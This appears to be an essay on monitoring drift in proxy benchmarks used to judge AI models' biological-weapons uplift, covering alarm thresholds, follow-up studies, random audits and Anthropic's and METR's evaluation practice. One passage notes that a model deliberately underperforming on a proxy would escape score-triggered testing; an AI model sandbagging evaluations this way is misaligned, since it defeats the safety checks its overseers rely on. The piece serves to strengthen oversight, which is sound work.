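Medical statisticians disagree about whether to correct for multiple tests. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that a trial of several distinct drugs needs no correction, just as separate trials of the same drugs would need none. They would correct for several doses of one drug, because success at any dose would support the same claim. They report that the *New England Journal of Medicine* requires correction in both cases. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, propose controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise.

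Practice is just as divided. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, found that 33 of 90 British trials corrected their analysis for multiplicity and 34 did not mention it. The distinction between related and distinct treatments is also hard to apply. The review's two assessors disagreed or were unsure about it for 37 of the 97 trials.

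Molloy and colleagues base their argument on which claim the tests support, and it is useful to group proxies the same way. An evaluator can reasonably judge a virology proxy and a cybersecurity proxy separately, because they support different safety claims. But five virology proxies that could each trigger the same safeguards should be judged together.

A developer does not need to correct for multiple comparisons if it claims that all its proxies still work only when each one passes an equivalence test at the 5% level. If any proxy has drifted beyond the tolerated amount, it will pass its own test at most 5% of the time, so the whole set will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, however many proxies there are. However, adding proxies makes it harder for a developer whose proxies are all sound to pass every test.

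A lenient limit suits drift alarms better than a strict one. Suppose each of the twenty proxies drifts about once in ten years, so about two drift each year. Raising the limit from h = 2 to the strict 4.8 avoids about one false alarm a year but delays each detection by 2.8 years. For every false alarm avoided, evaluators would spend between five and six more years relying on drifted proxies. The strict limit is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more harm than those extra years, which seems unlikely for a proxy used to decide on safeguards against biological weapons.

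If every alarm led to a full uplift trial, one false alarm a year would use up one of the two trials scheduled each year. People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Partial pooling would also reduce false alarms, but it could hide drift in a single proxy.

### Lenient alarms and a second stage

A two-stage scheme keeps the lenient limit, but the first alarm leads only to further study. Suppose the twenty independent charts use h = 2 and the follow-up wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. Confirmed false alarms would then come about 20 years apart, as they would under the strict limit. If the follow-up took six months and reliably recognised real drift, confirming it would take about 5.4 reruns instead of 10.

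The follow-up is the weak point, because one more ordinary anchor study, on a new model generation and tested at the 5% level, would confirm a real one-standard-deviation shift only 26% of the time. Retesting the same model with new volunteers would be worse in one respect, since it would tend to repeat a false alarm caused by that model happening to be unusually helpful for its proxy score.

The follow-up also needs new data, because reanalysing the study that triggered the alarm partly counts the same chance error twice. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* that existing two-stage methods generally require the screening result to be independent of the later test, or the relationship between them to be known. Their method requires neither. The evaluator chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 and starts with a cheap estimate F of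 the e-value that a costly study would produce. They run the study with probability 1 - γ/F, or never if F is below γ. If they run it, they use its e-value multiplied by 1 - γ; otherwise they use F.

With γ = 0.5, evaluators run a study 90% of the time when the estimate is 5 and half the time when it is 1. Without drift, the unstudied cases contribute at most γ to the expected result and the studied cases at most 1 - γ, so the expected result is at most 1. The result is therefore a valid e-value even if the estimates are useless, and evaluators can use it in e-BH.

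Letting chance decide whether to investigate a possible danger may be hard to defend. Lowering γ to 0.1 raises the probability of a study to 98% for an estimate of 5, but also to 90% for an estimate of 1, which means studying nearly everything. The method suits a large collection of minor proxies better than a few critical ones.

When an alarm is specific to one proxy, the second stage may not need an uplift study. An evaluator who suspects that questions have leaked can write new ones of the same difficulty and keep them private. With 322 questions in each set, a drop from 60% on the old set to 45% on the new one would be nearly four standard errors, far stronger evidence than any single anchor study in these examples could provide.

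## When to rerun an uplift study and how to respond to an alarm

The worked examples so far assume an anchor study every six months, regardless of the proxy scores. Evaluators could instead run one only when a proxy score looks worrying, or pick models to test at random. The choice affects how soon they detect drift and sometimes whether they can detect it at all.

### Fixed dates

The six-month interval comes from METR's February 2026 essay on the laboratory trial. METR argues that such trials are too slow to run before each release. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and four frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. METR therefore proposes checking the benchmarks with a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, each covering several models. If policymakers needed constant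 evidence for a time, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appeared.

METR requires that release decisions be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model running on the developer's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the developer can still tighten them, and a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The condition fails if the release can't be undone, such as when anyone can download the model's weights. It also fails if the stakes between trials are too high or the wait for the next one is too long.

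Developers can change the safeguards on a hosted model quickly. Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. That change reduced false positives, but a developer could tighten safeguards the same way.

However, "a few months" is too optimistic for proxy drift. Studies are six months apart, and the chart with h = 2 takes more than two years on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. METR's reasoning works best when uplift is large enough to show up in a single trial. If the proxy has a smaller, lasting error, the developer has to ask whether two years at higher risk would be tolerable.

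A fixed schedule also doesn't specify which models to test. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A single trial in that period could have covered perhaps two of them, and a developer free to choose could have picked the two it expected to look safest.

### Studies triggered by proxy scores

Anthropic in effect uses a triggered schedule, since it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier. But if the trigger is the proxy score, no one runs uplift trials on models whose proxy scores look safe.

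Suppose evaluators use the invented calibration line and run an anchor study only when it predicts a log odds ratio above 1.0, which corresponds to a proxy score above 69%. If the proxy then saturates and every new model scores 60%, the line always predicts 0.8 and the evaluators never run a study, even if the true log odds ratio climbs to 1.6 or higher. Without studies, they have no residuals to chart, so no alarm can sound. A model that deliberately underperformed on the proxy would escape testing in the same way.

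Schultzberg proves a general version of this result for commercial AI products. In his setting, a company releases a change if its gain on an offline test is large enough, drops it if the score falls far enough, and runs an experiment on users if the result lies in between. The company therefore learns the real effect only of the changes in the middle group. He shows that those data are compatible with any rate of useless or harmful releases from 0% to 100%. The company can fit a line to the middle group and extend it to the changes it releases without an experiment, but it cannot check the extension.

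Triggers that do not depend on the proxy score avoid this problem. Evaluators could run a study early when a powerful new tool appears, when developers adopt a new training method, or when two proxies that used to agree begin to diverge. These triggers should only add studies, never cancel them, because a period without triggers may only mean that nobody has noticed what has gone wrong.

### Random audits

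Schultzberg's remedy is to choose some of the cleared changes at random and run the user experiment anyway. He simulated a company that considered 150 changes per period and, under its rule, released about 19 of them without an experiment. The rule was meant to ensure that at most 10% of those releases would fail to help users, and at first about 6% failed.

In the seventh period, he introduced a break, after which test gains beyond a certain point went with smaller benefits to users, as might happen if developers had learned to optimize for the test. The share of releases that did not help users rose to 31%, or about six per period.

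One version of the company watched only the changes it was already sending for experiments. It detected the break in 1.7% of simulated runs, although some of the affected changes were in that group. Another version audited a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested. It detected the break in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods, and raised a false alarm before the break in 2.5% of runs. After an alarm, it went back to testing every change on users, which reduced harmful releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run.

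Detection would be slower with uplift studies. Auditing 40% of 19 releases gives about eight results per period, so the median delay of 3.5 periods is roughly 27 audits. At two anchor studies a year, 27 results would take more than 13 years. Schultzberg notes that a company with few releases needs a high audit rate to collect any results, and he leaves the best rate as an open question.

His proof about untested cases still applies here, because it does not depend on the number of cases. If evaluators never test models that the proxy clears, they cannot learn whether it is right to clear them, however long they wait. Even one such test a year is therefore better than none.

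The importance of choosing a model at random depends on the kind of drift. Suppose a proxy clears eight models a year and evaluators can test one of them. Any of the eight would provide evidence if the proxy now underestimates them all, but if it underestimates only one, a random draw has a one-in-eight chance of picking it. The main benefit of randomness is that the developer cannot steer the study towards a favourable model. Stronger models can have a higher chance of selection, as long as every cleared model has some chance and the evaluators weight the results accordingly.

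Choosing the dates at random is less attractive, partly because laboratories and recruiters need notice. If evaluators had a one-in-six chance of starting a study each month, they would still average two a year, but they would run none in 11% of years. The average wait between the start of drift and the next study would double from three months to six.

A sensible compromise would be to run trials on fixed dates and include two models in each, the strongest new model and one drawn at random from those the proxy had cleared. METR has observed that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding the second model is relatively cheap. An outside body should make the draw after the developer has published the list of models.

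### Choosing between costly and cheap studies

*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) studies how to detect a change when observations are expensive. In its setting, an experimenter can run one of several experiments at each step, or none, and must limit how often each is used before the change.

Their rule varies the CUSUM chart. While the running sum is at or above zero, the observer runs the best experiment. An ordinary CUSUM chart resets a negative sum to zero, but this rule keeps it as a measure of how reassuring the results have been. When the sum is negative, the observer switches to cheaper experiments and, if these are also reassuring, stops observing for a while. The sum then rises by a small fixed amount at each step. Once it has recovered, or after a preset number of steps, the observer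 returns to the best experiment.

In an illustration with three experiments, the change came at the 50th step. By then, the rule had used the best experiment only six times, compared with 49 times for a chart that always used it. Both took about the same time to detect the change.

Lubenia and Banerjee rank the experiments by how clearly each would reveal the smallest change that might occur in it. In their example, the observer knows only that the first experiment would shift by 0.5 to 4.5 standard deviations and the third by 1 to 3. The third ranks best because its smallest possible shift is larger, even though the true shifts are 2.5 for the first and 2 for the third. By the same logic, a controlled trial with a modest but dependable signal could rank above an expert exercise that might show a large change or none.

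Evaluators cannot adopt the rule as it stands. Its guarantee of near-optimal delay holds only as false alarms become extremely rare, when a fixed extra delay no longer matters. With the settings in the illustration, the rule can select experiments other than the best one for up to 32 steps each time the sum falls below zero, which would be more than two and a half years if each step were a month. The rule also assumes that every experiment responds to the change. The proxy therefore cannot serve as the cheap experiment, because it may look normal while its relationship to uplift is changing.

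A smaller human study could fill that role. With the invented variances, a full anchor study of 133 people per group has a residual variance of 0.10, and a study of 40 per group has a variance of 0.24. The small study therefore provides 42% as much information about a given shift (0.10/0.24) with 30% of the participants. Several small studies can detect a shift better than one large study with the same total number of participants, provided that each tests a new model generation. This comparison ignores fixed costs, so the case for small studies is stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work.

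The advantage disappears if the cheaper task responds only weakly to the drift. If it shows half the shift, each small study is worth about a tenth of a full one. Evaluators can check how strongly it responds by running both kinds of study on the same generation whenever a full anchor study is due. The cheaper study remains an unvalidated proxy until they have done this several times.

Anthropic has begun to use some quicker human studies. For Mythos 5.1, it asked its own STEM fellows to attempt a task that outside experts had also attempted, with similar instructions. The resulting plans were rated only marginally feasible. Staff are easy to recruit again for the next model, but they may know Anthropic's models better than most attackers would.

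Anthropic also asks participants in its tabletop exercises whether they could have finished without the model. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine said it would have been impossible. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes figures of 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other. The question is easy to repeat, but participants' guesses about what they could have done are a poor substitute for a control group.

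### Acting before the answer is certain

The mildest response to an alarm is to repeat the anchor study, ideally with both the model that set off the alarm and a newer one. If the first model's uplift returns to the predicted level, the alarm probably came from chance or something peculiar to the original study. If the newer model's uplift also exceeds the level predicted for it, drift becomes more likely.

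Repeating an uplift study may take six months, and the developer will probably release several more models in that time. The developer should therefore widen the safety margin on the proxy at once and narrow it again if the new results are reassuring.

Suppose a developer applies stricter safeguards when the predicted log odds ratio reaches 1.4, a fourfold increase in the odds of success. On the invented calibration line, the prediction reaches 1.4 at a proxy score of 83%. In the eight-study series, the last four residuals average 1.1 standard deviations, or 0.34 on the log-odds scale, and the upper 95% limit for the drift is 0.60. Subtracting 0.60 from 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.8, so the stricter safeguards should now apply from a score of 60%. The table shows the result for different numbers of studies with the same average residual.

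| Studies since the drift began | Upper limit for the drift | Score at which safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 63% |

The figures are calculated as if the calibration line, the scatter and the date of the change were known, so a real margin should be wider. The figures also give the developer a reason to pay for more studies, because better evidence allows a less restrictive threshold.

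A wide margin inconveniences legitimate users. Fable 5's safeguards, before Anthropic revised them, could divert ordinary questions about laboratory results and symptoms to a weaker model. That inconvenience is tolerable for a few months while the developer reruns the study, but imposing it indefinitely requires a better reason.

The developer can act quickly only if the safeguards already exist. METR estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological requests took teams of engineers months to build. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to work out in advance which results would call for them.

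### Recalibrating or retiring the proxy

If the repeat confirms the drift, the developer can recalibrate the proxy. To correct a constant offset, they add the average residual since the change to every prediction. Chance error alone leaves the corrected odds ratio uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction after one study and about 1.4 after four. A changed slope takes longer to correct because estimating it requires studies of models with widely separated scores.

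Recalibration can also be falsely reassuring. In Schultzberg's simulation, a third version of the company kept refitting its rule to audit results but had no alarm to stop untested releases. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 per run to 31, mainly because the company released fewer changes. But the share of releases that did not help users was 36%, higher than the 31% without audits. After the break, no threshold on the test score could have brought that share below 21%, so the company needed to stop releasing changes on test scores alone.

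A developer should retire a proxy when its scores no longer separate models that differ in uplift, or when the test no longer measures anything relevant. Anthropic gives the second reason for its plan to drop the DNA-screening test, whose automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not.

If the models from earlier anchor studies are still available, the developer can run a replacement test on all of them within days and fit a calibration line to the existing uplift results. If the developer chose the test because it fitted those results best, the next anchor study will be its first independent check.

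Changing how a test is scored needs similar care. On a task where models predict and design RNA sequences, Anthropic now reports two new measures because they distinguish recent models better. It still applies its original thresholds to the original measures, so the verdicts remain comparable with those for earlier models.

### Giving up the inability argument

The strongest response to an alarm is to stop arguing that the model cannot help and rely on safeguards instead. Anthropic has done this for its lower chemical and biological threshold, which concerns known weapons. It says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that threshold, but treats the model as if it does. The protections include real-time filters, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for finding weaknesses, and measures to prevent theft of the model.

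Once those protections are in place, drift in a proxy for the lower threshold matters less, because the developer no longer uses low scores to justify weaker safeguards. Monitoring should then focus on the higher threshold, for novel weapons, which Anthropic still argues its models have not reached.

That argument has become harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It made the same decision for Opus 5 in July and, with some uncertainty, for Mythos 5.1 in September. But it restricted access to some biology research capabilities more tightly in both Mythos models than in Opus 5, which in effect widened the safety margin without a formal alarm.

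Automated tests no longer provide much reassurance about Mythos 5.1. It exceeded Anthropic's marks for notable capability on both long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test, and at least the first mark on each of the two tests meant for the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore relies on human-run exercises, in which experts found that the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and misread the literature. Most participants used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released model, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. If its suspicion is right, the exercises may have understated the released model's uplift.

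The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic's verdict still criticised its reliance on a few experts' judgement. They estimated that the human participants in the RNA task had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had arranged one for other risks.

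Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. Its next tabletop exercise was larger. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but not whether any of them reviewed the decision on the higher threshold.

Anthropic again concluded in November that the model had not crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), general users get the version with strict biology safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for the other version. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. No submission in the exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he doubts that this approach will reveal a sudden jump in advance.

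A developer that decides what counts as an alarm only after seeing the results can always find a reason to wait for one more study. It could instead commit before the next study, for example by promising to treat the higher threshold as crossed if two teams score at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility. The figure of 5 is invented, and experts might prefer another, but with any fixed figure outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise.
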